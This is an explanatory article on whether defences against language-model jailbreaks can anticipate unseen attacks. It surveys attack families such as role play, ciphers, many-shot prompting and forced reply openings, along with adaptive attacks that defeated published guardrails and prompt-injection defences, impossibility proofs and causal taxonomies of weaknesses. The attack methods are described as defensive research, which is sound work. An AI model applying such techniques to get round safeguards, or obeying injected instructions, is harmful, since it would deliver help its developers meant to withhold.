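# Defending language models against unknown jailbreaks: can weaknesses be known in advance?

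## Jailbreaks, attack families and what makes an attack unknown

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as working instructions for a weapon or for breaking into a computer network. People have found jailbreaks for chat models since these models reached the public. Usually, someone finds a way past the safeguards, the developer repairs them, and someone finds another way. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by the AI company Anthropic about a model whose safeguards outside researchers had partly bypassed, states that it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. People still disagree about whether defenders can prepare for kinds of jailbreak that nobody has used yet, or can only repair weaknesses that attackers have already shown them. They disagree partly because "unknown" can mean anything from an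 old trick in new wording to a flaw that nobody suspected.

### Refusals and guardrails

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. At that stage, it will continue a harmful request much as it would any other. Refusals come from later training. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Then they usually train it on preferences. People or other models compare answers to the same request, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence and notes that the resulting models can still produce unsafe content.

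Safety training changes how likely the model is to refuse inputs that resemble the training examples, but it does not write a rule into the model. The developer has to test how far this change extends to other inputs. A jailbreak works on inputs the change does not extend to, either because another objective outweighs the refusal or because the safety training never covered that form of input.

A guardrail is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs, its outputs or its internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes between input and output. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) stress in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, that a guardrail does not change the model's weights. When the guardrail flags something, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's answer. A jailbreak of a guarded system therefore has to defeat both the model's safety training and the classifier.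 Developers also add other layers. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls and later monitoring of use alongside classifiers and safety training.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Suppose a guarded model receives 100 jailbreak attempts and 900 harmless requests. The guardrail flags 90 of the attempts, so its true positive rate is 90%. The model itself refuses four of the ten that pass and gives harmful help in response to the other six, so the attack success rate is 6%. The guardrail also flags 18 of the harmless requests, a false positive rate of 2%. If the model's safety training makes it refuse another nine, the system refuses 27 harmless requests in total, an over-refusal rate of 3%.

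Real traffic contains a much smaller share of attacks, which makes the false positive rate more important. If 100 in a million requests were attacks, the same guardrail would still catch 90 of them, but it would also block about 20,000 harmless requests.

The attack success rate is the least reliable of these figures. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce the rates published in earlier studies. One reason is that some studies count any answer short of an explicit refusal as a success, while others count only an answer that delivers the harmful help. For their own benchmark, built for the AI testing consortium MLCommons, they gave eight models with publicly downloadable weights 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then as rewritten by known attacks. An automated judge rated 11.08% of responses to the plain requests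 as unsafe, and 18.65% of responses to the rewritten ones. But when the team compared the judge with human labels, it had wrongly rated 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe and 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe. A judge with those error rates throughout could not have produced a total as low as 18.65%, so its error rates must vary with the kind of response, and the percentages are more useful as a rough ranking than as measurements.

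A success rate also depends on the attack used to measure it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that an automated genetic search defeated a guard model in 3% of attempts. A second attack, driven by a language model, defeated the same guard in about 19%, although it tried a median of 24 candidates per request against the search's 720. When the safeguard was an added prompt encouraging refusal, the genetic search did better, succeeding in 75% of attempts against 7% for the language model. The two attacks rank the safeguards in opposite orders, so a developer who ran only one of them could keep the wrong safeguard. The hardest test is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it.

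### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work in the same way. The weakness is the property of the model or its safeguards that the family exploits. Neither has much to do with the topic of the request, since an attacker can use one method to ask for many different things. A jailbreak that works for many different harmful requests is a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic regards this kind as the most concerning; a narrow one unlocks a specific behaviour and little else. The main families are these:

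- Role play: the attacker asks the model to speak as a character, or to write within a story, where the usual limits supposedly do not apply.
- Encoding or translation: the attacker puts the request into a cipher, an unusual script or a language that safety training covered poorly.
- Persuasion: the attacker uses argument, claimed authority, urgency or flattery, much as one would to influence a person.
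- Multi-turn escalation: the attacker opens with harmless questions and moves a little closer to the real request with each message.
- Many examples in a long context: the attacker fills the input with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, and the model continues the pattern.
- Optimised text suffixes: a search program finds a string of characters, often meaningless to a reader, that makes the model more likely to comply when it follows the request.
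- Images or audio: the attacker places part of the request in a picture or a recording, outside the written text.

Catalogues divide attacks into families differently. Giarrusso and colleagues also count seven families, but theirs are different. They group gradual escalation and many-example attacks together as ways of manipulating conversational context, and put prompts in which the user pretends to have special privileges in a separate family. Maple and colleagues sort single-message attacks alone into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. An attack can therefore be a new family in one catalogue and a variant of an existing family in another. Attackers also combine methods. When Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian model, most of the 1,364 conversations they collected needed more than one label.

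The families differ in how well they work, and the differences depend on the model. In the MLCommons benchmark, role play and similar templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding was among several categories that did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Yet *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers of deployed safeguards, and 19 of them rely on ciphers. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot decode a message answers harmlessly because it cannot read the request, and that the attack begins to work only once the model is capable enough to do so. This would explain both results, and it would mean that a family that fails today may succeed against a stronger model without any change in the attack.

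Test collections also cover the families unevenly. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn in an earlier paper from the same project, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, that widely publicised styles tend to dominate these collections while less visible mechanisms get little attention. A defender who trains on such a collection may have few examples of a family that other people know well.

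### Four grades of unknown attack

An attack is unknown if the defender had no example of it when building the defence. Published definitions are similar. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) treats an attack as unseen when no known attack method, applied to the model in question, explains the incoming prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which studies a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production, separates new techniques from ordinarily phrased requests about harmful topics that the guardrail's training never covered. Neither definition measures how new a technique is, but the chance of preparing for it depends on that, so four grades of novelty are worth separating.

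Grade 1 is a new instance of a known family, in which the attacker uses a known method with new wording. For example, an attacker might write an ordinary role-play jailbreak around an invented character and plot that no defender has seen.

Grade 2 is a new variant of a known family, in which the method itself changes in a way that the defender's examples do not cover. For example, a developer might train a guardrail on requests in common encodings and then face requests in a language that is rare online. Wang and colleagues cite two studies that found safety training to be less robust in languages such as Zulu.

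Grade 3 is a new family that exploits a known weakness. The many-example attack, published in 2024, is a fair illustration. It was new as a jailbreak, but it exploits in-context learning, which researchers had been studying for years. In-context learning is the tendency of language models to continue a pattern set by examples in their input.

Grade 4 is a new weakness, a property of the model or its safeguards that no defender had identified. The first encoded jailbreaks of chat models were probably grade 4. They showed that a model could read and answer a request in a form that its refusal training did not cover. Giarrusso and colleagues trace the description of that weakness to work from 2023.

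Whether a new attack family exploits a new weakness depends on how broadly the weakness is described. A weakness can fairly be called known if, before the attack, someone had described it precisely enough to suggest a test for it. A broader description, such as "safety training does not cover every input", fits almost any jailbreak. If such descriptions counted, almost no weakness would be new, and defenders would still not know where to look.

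The grades also matter for interpreting experiments, because a defence that copes with new wording may fail against a new family. In a held-out family test, researchers leave one attack family out of the defence's training data and then test the defence on it. This simulates a new family but not necessarily a new weakness, because the remaining families may exploit the same weakness. In a dated test, researchers train the defence on earlier attacks and test it on later ones, which may be of any grade.

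### How far the comparison with software goes

Computer security has long distinguished new attacks from new weaknesses. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, so the vendor has had zero days to prepare. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reviewed 937 distinct records of documented incidents over 20 years and concluded that the incidents arose from undisclosed vulnerabilities, not from novel attack behaviour. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that had gone undisclosed for more than eight years. It gave attackers a new way to run their own code on someone else's machine, which is among the oldest aims in the field.

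This conclusion is nearly true by definition. Almost all the records come from two public databases that include only software flaws attackers exploited before disclosure, so an incident with new behaviour but no new flaw could not appear in them. The authors also collected 42 incidents themselves, regardless of mechanism. These are better evidence, but the sample is small and the authors still had to decide which events qualified. The review makes a good case for separating the two kinds of novelty, but it is weak evidence of how often each occurs.

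Another of its results is less circular. Memory corruption, a class of programming error the industry has known about for decades, accounts for about 71% of the 380 zero-days in Google's database. Those flaws were new instances of a known class, which is roughly what anyone hoping to predict jailbreaks would like to find in language models.

Jibunoh and colleagues do not count a new technique against a known vulnerability as a zero-day. By that standard, a jailbreak would be a zero-day only if it exploited a new weakness. The defender would have had some notice of an attack that was only a new instance, variant or family.

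Knowing about a weakness is more useful in software than in language models, because a programmer can find the faulty lines, correct them and check that the exploit no longer works. A model's weakness is spread across billions of numerical weights and often comes from an ability that users want, such as reading ciphers or staying in character. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks partly accounts for this by allowing a higher rating when an attack exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

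Developers usually repair a jailbreak by further training the model or a guardrail, and they measure the result as the percentage of attempts blocked. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic judged the original bypass minor, so the case is weak evidence of how dangerous jailbreaks are, but it shows that a patch can interfere with legitimate use while leaving the model's underlying ability in place.

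The institutions for handling software flaws are also older than those for jailbreaks. AI developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on a reported jailbreak, according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Software flaws have a common severity score, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was still proposing one for jailbreaks in November 2026, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

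### Four positions

Some hold that defence will remain reactive, because defenders can build only from attacks already seen, and attackers will keep finding families and weaknesses that those examples do not cover. Advocates of predictive defence argue that the weaknesses are few and lasting enough to map, so defenders can prepare for an attack family before anyone has seen an example of it. Proponents of attack-agnostic defence think that nobody needs to foresee the attack, because a safeguard can target what all successful attacks share, such as a harmful output. Advocates of fast response would also do without foresight. They would detect a new jailbreak after its first few uses, then block it and its close relatives before it does much harm.

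## The case that defences built on known attacks stay reactive

Developers train a defence on a sample of attacks, which they collect or generate with known methods. An attacker can probe the defence before choosing an input, and will look for one unlike those the defence handles well. If the attacker can find one, the next successful attack will lie outside the sample, and the developers will learn of it only afterwards.

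One early kind of guardrail, for example, measures a prompt's perplexity, meaning how improbable the text is according to a language model, and blocks prompts that score too high. Wang and colleagues point out that this works only against optimised suffixes, because their gibberish raises the score. An attacker who knows about the filter can avoid it by writing ordinary sentences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that real attacks will "inevitably be out of distribution", meaning unlike the data the defence was built on. The order of moves does not establish this by itself, because a defence might generalise from its sample to everything an attacker could try, in which case moving second would gain the attacker nothing. The argument needs either evidence that defences do not generalise this far or a proof that they cannot.

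### What adversarial training guarantees

Adversarial training is the most systematic way to build a defence from attacks. The developer attacks the model during training and corrects it on the attacks that work. The standard formulation comes from image classification, where an adversarial example is a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice that nevertheless make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as

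$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image with the correct label $y$, $\theta$ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, and the loss $L$ is high when the classifier is wrong. $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ the attacker may make, for example those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the change in $S$ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses the $\theta$ that makes this worst-case loss, averaged over images, as small as possible.

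If the developer gets the value close to zero, the classifier will withstand almost every change in $S$, including changes that nobody has tried. Adversarial training can therefore, in principle, protect against unknown attacks in $S$. In practice the protection was partial. Mądry and colleagues' best classifier of handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran, and their classifier of small colour photographs kept 46%.

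A low loss on the attacks in $S$ puts no upper limit on the loss from attacks outside $S$. If the real attacker chooses from a larger set $T$ that contains all of $S$, the worst attack in $T$ is at least as damaging as the worst in $S$, since the attacker keeps every old option. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) points out that this doesn't show how much more damaging it is. A developer who has reduced the loss on $S$ to 0.05 knows only that the loss on $T$ is at least 0.05.

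Dai and colleagues prove a limit on the gap. The limit depends on how far the classifier's internal features can shift when the attacker can use any attack in $T$. The developer can measure that shift only on $S$, and must assume some relation between the two sets to apply the limit to $T$. Classifiers they trained to keep the shift small resisted several unforeseen image attacks better, so robustness can extend beyond $S$, although the formula doesn't guarantee it.

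For jailbreaks, even defining $S$ is hard. A developer can define the permitted changes to an image by their size, but a paraphrase, a short story, a cipher and a long conversation have no common measure of distance from the plain request. Developers usually train on a finite set of examples from known methods instead. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences trained this way stay brittle when the examples omit some of the attackers' strategies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, lists overfitting to the training attacks as the method's main limitation.

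Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied what a defender can do without any description of $S$. In one of their settings, the defender learns of each successful attack by a real attacker and updates the classifier. For some classes of classifier, they prove an upper bound on the total number of successful attacks that holds whatever $S$ contains. The bound depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make.

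This defence is purely reactive, but it guarantees that the losses will eventually stop. The guarantee assumes that the defender notices every successful attack and, in its simplest version, that some classifier in the class would resist them all. The dimension can also be infinite, even for rules that split a continuous scale at a single point. If the defender stops updating, a change in the attacks can raise the error rate again.

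### The record with image classifiers

Researchers had seen defences broken for several years, mostly in image classifiers, before chat models reached the public. That experience made the adaptive attacker the field's standard test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) specifies that this attacker starts only after the defence is complete. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already reported that combining several weak defences did not stop such an attacker.

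Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven made it hard for standard attack programs to calculate which changes to an image would help, but did not remove the harmful changes. The team bypassed six of these defences completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. Under attack, a model trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of the test images correctly, compared with 15% for a model trained with the other method. Even the better method gave only limited robustness when the attacker measured the size of a change differently, which is a practical example of the formula's weakness outside $S$.

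Better testing did not end the cycle. Almost no new defence came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on thirteen recent defences that substantially lowered the accuracy of every one from its claimed level. These attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations. Defence papers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The tools for a proper test already existed, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated.

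### Twelve language-model defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied the same kind of test to twelve published language model defences of different types, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attacks were largely automatic, though the team wrote separate scoring rules for some defences, so the 2020 conclusion about automation is now mostly, but not entirely, out of date.

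Most of the tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The table below gives the success rates of the automated attacks. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the team followed each defence's own test procedure where possible.

| Defence | How it works | Threat in the test | Attack success rate |
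|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's task | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Jailbreak | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on adversarial examples | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on adversarial examples | Prompt injection | 100% of cases tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on adversarial examples | Prompt injection | 96% |
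| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Prompt injection | Above 80% |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions in two runs | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

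The three defences that train on adversarial examples are the most relevant here, because their developers expected a varied set of known attacks to teach the model to resist new ones. Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, but an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time on tasks from the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early results on images, where training on a fixed set of precomputed attacks also failed to generalise. They think only training that searches for the worst attack at every step has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

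Fitting to a sample cannot be the whole explanation, because Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching failed just as badly without any training on attacks. They consist only of extra instructions and markers. The underlying models must themselves be easy to redirect, whatever attacks the defence has seen. The jailbreak tests also covered only RPO and Circuit Breakers, neither of which is a classifier that reads the model's output. Hopes for attack-agnostic defence rest largely on such classifiers.

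The team also ran a competition with prize money, in which more than 500 people tried to plant instructions that would mislead AI agents protected by some of these defences. The participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, with a case counted as a success if any one participant solved it. That is the right measure for a jailbreak that its finder will publish, but it doesn't show much about what a single attacker of ordinary skill could do.

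Developers can fairly object that these attackers had large advantages. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence at all, not how many resources that would take. When the automated search attacked a classifier, it also received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which the operator of a public service has no reason to reveal. An attacker without scores and with a limited number of attempts would probably do worse. But the search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how that defence worked, and the human participants succeeded with less information than the search had, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could overcome it in a day, but a day's delay has some value to a developer who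 uses it to respond.

### What repeated attempts explain

Tests from 2026 also show a gap between fixed and adapted attacks, though often a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that adapted attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had looked strong on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. The adapted attacks ran on 40 cases drawn from those already known to be vulnerable, so the figure probably overstates the risk across all cases. Fixed attacks can mislead because a model may already resist them without a defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that automatically generates adapted prompt injections, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have seemed nearly perfect.

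In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) investigated where the gap comes from. They protected two small models from 2024 with defences that need no training. One reminded the model of its safety obligations, another marked the user's message as data, and a layered version combined both and had the model check its own answer for harm. They first tried each of 300 harmful requests from a fixed benchmark once. Then another language model pursued the same goals, making up to ten attempts per request and revising its prompt after reading each reply.

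With ten attempts, success rates rose by 8 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model and the defence. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 34.0% to 74.3% with no defence and from 9.7% to 45.0% against the layered defence. Bayoumi and colleagues then repeated the attack on 100 requests while hiding the replies from the attacker, who learned only that each attempt had failed. The attack still succeeded on 41 of the requests against the layered defence.

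Most of the gain on that model therefore came from trying again rather than from studying the defence. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed about 64% of the time, which is more than the attacker achieved. The real attempts were not independent, since some requests are harder than others, but the attacker could have reached the observed rate without much skill at adapting.

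This changes the reactive argument somewhat, because the attacker does not have to see the defence as long as attempts vary and failures have little consequence. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a defender has to cover many techniques while an attacker needs only one that works, so any measure of robustness depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The layered defence did raise the number of attempts needed, but it also refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of a set of harmless requests worded to look harmful.

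### Proofs that some attack exists

Experiments on existing defences don't settle whether a better defence would withstand attack. Several theorems set limits on all defences of a given type, but these limits depend heavily on the theorems' assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

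$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Safety training makes the weight $\alpha$ small. If it stays above zero and the two components are different enough, then some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as $P_-$. The length that suffices, in sentences, is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly an average sentence from $P_-$ distinguishes it from $P_+$, and $\epsilon$ is how far the resulting behaviour may fall short of $P_-$. The proof relies on the way a model adapts to its context. Each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds that the model will continue in the manner of $P_-$ by about $e^{\beta}$. Repeated multiplication overtakes any starting weight, however small.

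Wolf and colleagues estimated ranges for LLaMA-family models that include $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$ and $\beta = 10$. With these values and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion, and the formula gives 2.4 sentences, so three are enough. Making the component a million times rarer would add only about 1.4 sentences. In this framework, training that makes bad behaviour rare therefore gives little protection, and the theorem would stop applying only if the behaviour were removed altogether.

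The theorem applies to a model with fixed weights and no guardrail, and only if prompts can be as long as the formula requires. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that limiting prompt length could, in theory, serve as a guardrail. Their experiments used Llama 2, a 2023 model, and behaviours such as agreeableness, with separately tuned models standing in for the two components. Developers have since added classifiers around their main models, and a prompt that shifts the main model's behaviour may still trigger one.

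In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study such classifiers, in the form of filters that read prompts and run much faster than the model they protect. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no fast filter can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that a sender can create quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing. A filter limited to less computing than this cannot distinguish a puzzle containing a harmful request from an innocent prompt, while a model with enough computing opens the puzzle and complies.

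The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. It also concerns a model that Ball and colleagues designed for the proof. They concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that vulnerabilities that look artificial sometimes turn up in practice. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed a theoretical curiosity. That is a reason for caution, but the theorem rules out only a filter design that works for every possible model. It leaves open whether some filter works well for the particular model a developer wants to protect.

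Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the output, and it holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to recognise. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise, as may be true of some weapon instructions. These results concern filters that cannot look inside the model, so they do not cover guardrails that read its internal activations.

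Some policies cannot be enforced perfectly, even with unlimited computing power. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. No algorithm can do this for a rule against all computer programs that would do something harmful when run, so any guardrail for that rule makes infinitely many mistakes. Amer and colleagues stress that this sets no minimum for the average error, and that a guardrail can still be accurate in ordinary use. But attackers search for the mistakes, so a low average error is only partly reassuring.

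### Whether a guaranteed attack can be foreseen

A proof that every defence of some type can be beaten does not show that nobody could have predicted the successful attacks. Every whole number has a larger one, which anyone can find by adding one. Likewise, every guardrail might have some input that defeats it, and all those inputs might be new wordings of role play or new ciphers. The theorems are therefore compatible with attackers never going beyond grade 2 of the four grades of novelty.

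Two of the proofs describe the attack they prove exists. Wolf and colleagues build their prompt from text typical of the bad behaviour, and they used this method on a real model. The many-example attack of 2024 works in a loosely similar way. The proof concerns behaviour in general and could not be used to predict a particular jailbreak, but a developer who took it seriously in 2023 had good reason to test long prompts of this kind.

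Ball and colleagues describe a gap in computing power between a model and its filter. Attackers who use ciphers exploit a related gap, in which the model can decode text that the guardrail cannot. Ball and colleagues' theorem came after these attacks, so it did not predict them, but it does explain why a filter with much less computing power than the model is a weakness to test for. The result of Amer and colleagues is less useful for deciding what to test, because it shows that errors exist but not where to look for them.

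The experiments also provide little evidence of unforeseeable attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that they proposed no fundamentally new attack, and that existing ideas were enough once carefully adapted. When a defence only added instructions to the prompt, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with it and without it. Tramèr and colleagues had also needed only well-known tools. Most of these attacks were probably new instances or variants of known families. The exact inputs were new to the defenders, but that does not show that nobody could have anticipated the method.

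This weakens the prediction that defence must stay reactive because attackers will always invent something new. It also counts against predictive defence. A complete list of attack families in 2025 would have included most of what defeated the twelve defences, but the defences would still have failed, because their developers could not turn knowledge of a family into protection against all its variants. A map of weaknesses would have to help developers do that as well as identify the next family.

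## The case that a map of weaknesses can predict new attacks

Security researchers have used a map of weaknesses to find previously unreported attacks, though on computer processors rather than language models. To save time, a modern processor carries out some instructions before it is clear that the program needs them, and discards the results if it doesn't. The discarded work leaves traces, for instance in the cache, a small store of recently used data. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, the first attacks that recover secrets from such traces, and variants followed quickly.

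Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, sorted the variants by root cause. Spectre attacks exploit a wrong prediction about what the program will do next. Meltdown attacks exploit an instruction that triggers an error, after which the processor briefly keeps working with data it should have withheld. The team further divided the Spectre attacks by which component makes the prediction and how the attacker trains it to predict wrongly. An attacker can train most of these components in four ways, because the training can use the targeted branch of a program or another branch with a matching address, and can run inside the victim's program or in a separate one.

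Canella and colleagues' classification produced several combinations that earlier work had overlooked. They ran attacks from it on Intel, AMD and ARM processors and found six new ones: four ways of training a Spectre attack and two Meltdown effects. They also recorded combinations that failed. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (Xiong, 2020) used a similar classification to assess whether potential new attacks were feasible.

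Advocates of predictive defence hope to do the same for jailbreaks. Processors are easier to study because engineers designed the components and know what each one is for. Nobody has a comparable list of a language model's components and their functions, and a jailbreak that works once may fail on the next attempt.

### Classifying by form, by defence and by cause

Most jailbreak taxonomies sort attacks by what the prompt looks like or how the attacker produced it, according to Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026). One of their examples is a study that grouped 448 handwritten prompts into types such as role play and disguised intent.

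A catalogue of known techniques can help a defender recognise them. When Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 their taxonomy, it recognised 71 of 91 successful jailbreak conversations as attempts, compared with 60 without the taxonomy. But all 91 came from the collection they had used to refine the taxonomy, and none was harmless, so the test can't show whether the taxonomy helps with new attacks or how many false positives it causes.

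A classification of jailbreaks by form can include a new family only after somebody has seen an example. A defender who knows about role play and ciphers can think of more characters, more ciphers, or a character who speaks in cipher. These are new instances, variants and combinations of known families, and the classification gives no reason to expect any of them to work.

A classification by the defence bypassed starts from the system instead. Developers know which safeguards a product has before anyone attacks it, so they can ask what each one would miss. A classification by cause starts from how developers train models and where that training leaves gaps. Either kind can have an entry for an attack that does not exist yet, because both rest on facts about the system that defenders can know in advance.

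A cipher, a rare language and a picture of a written request look nothing alike, but they may all work as jailbreaks because the model can read them and its safety training did not cover them. If so, there is reason to expect jailbreaks in the next format that models learn to read, whatever it looks like. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) recommends classifying jailbreaks by cause because this addresses why they succeed rather than how attackers write them.

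### What a predictive map needs

To make useful predictions, a classification by defence or cause needs a causal account, which gives defenders a reason to expect an attack where none has appeared. It also needs a rule for generating new entries, as when Canella and colleagues paired each component with each way of training it. Without a rule, the entries are limited to what the classification's writers can imagine.

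Researchers have to define the map's categories before the new attacks arrive, since anyone can stretch a category afterwards to fit them. They also have to date their predictions and say what would count as a failure, because a prediction such as "attackers will find new ways to disguise requests" can never turn out false.

Finally, each entry needs a defence that a developer could build without an example of the attack. Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve defences even though the main attack families were already known. In the processor case, the different causes led to different repairs. A chip designer can block Meltdown by making the processor return a dummy value instead of the forbidden data, but blocking Spectre requires coordinated changes to hardware and software.

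### Two causes of jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two features of how developers train models. Several later taxonomies draw on this causal account.

One weakness is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. A prompt can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an apparently harmless instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. For example, the user might tell the model to open its reply with words that rarely precede a refusal. Once the model has done so, the most plausible continuation is a helpful answer.

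The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from much larger and more varied text data than developers use for safety training, so it can understand and answer requests in forms that they never trained it to refuse. Ciphers and rare languages are obvious examples. Wei and colleagues also included unusual output formats and long strings of unrelated instructions.

The two causes lead to different predictions. If objectives compete, a larger model trained the same way should remain vulnerable, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. Wei and colleagues point out that a common form of safety training penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which builds in some trade-off against safety. They suggest that developers may have to teach human values from the first stage of training.

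If safety training generalises less widely than ability, more capable models should acquire new weaknesses, since safety training may not cover each new skill. A guardrail less capable than the model should also miss attacks that only the model can decode. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model, and called this safety-capability parity.

### How well the evidence supports the two causes

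Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, most of them based on the two causes, against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They started with 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing. On each model, at least one method worked for every request. They then ran the three best attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. One combination of techniques succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

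The attacks' high success rates do not show that they work for the proposed reasons. Versions of some attacks were also already circulating, so the theory did not lead to all of them. The ablations, in which the team changed one detail of an attack and ran it again, are better evidence. On GPT-4, telling the model how to begin its reply succeeded on 22% of the 32 requests, but on only 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on 25%, and the reversed rules succeeded on none. These differences amount to only five and eight requests, but both are in the direction that the theory of competing objectives predicts.

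Encoded requests were a test of mismatched generalisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful help for 3% of requests in one common encoding, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not understand the input. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful help for 34% of requests. As the account predicts, the more capable model was more vulnerable.

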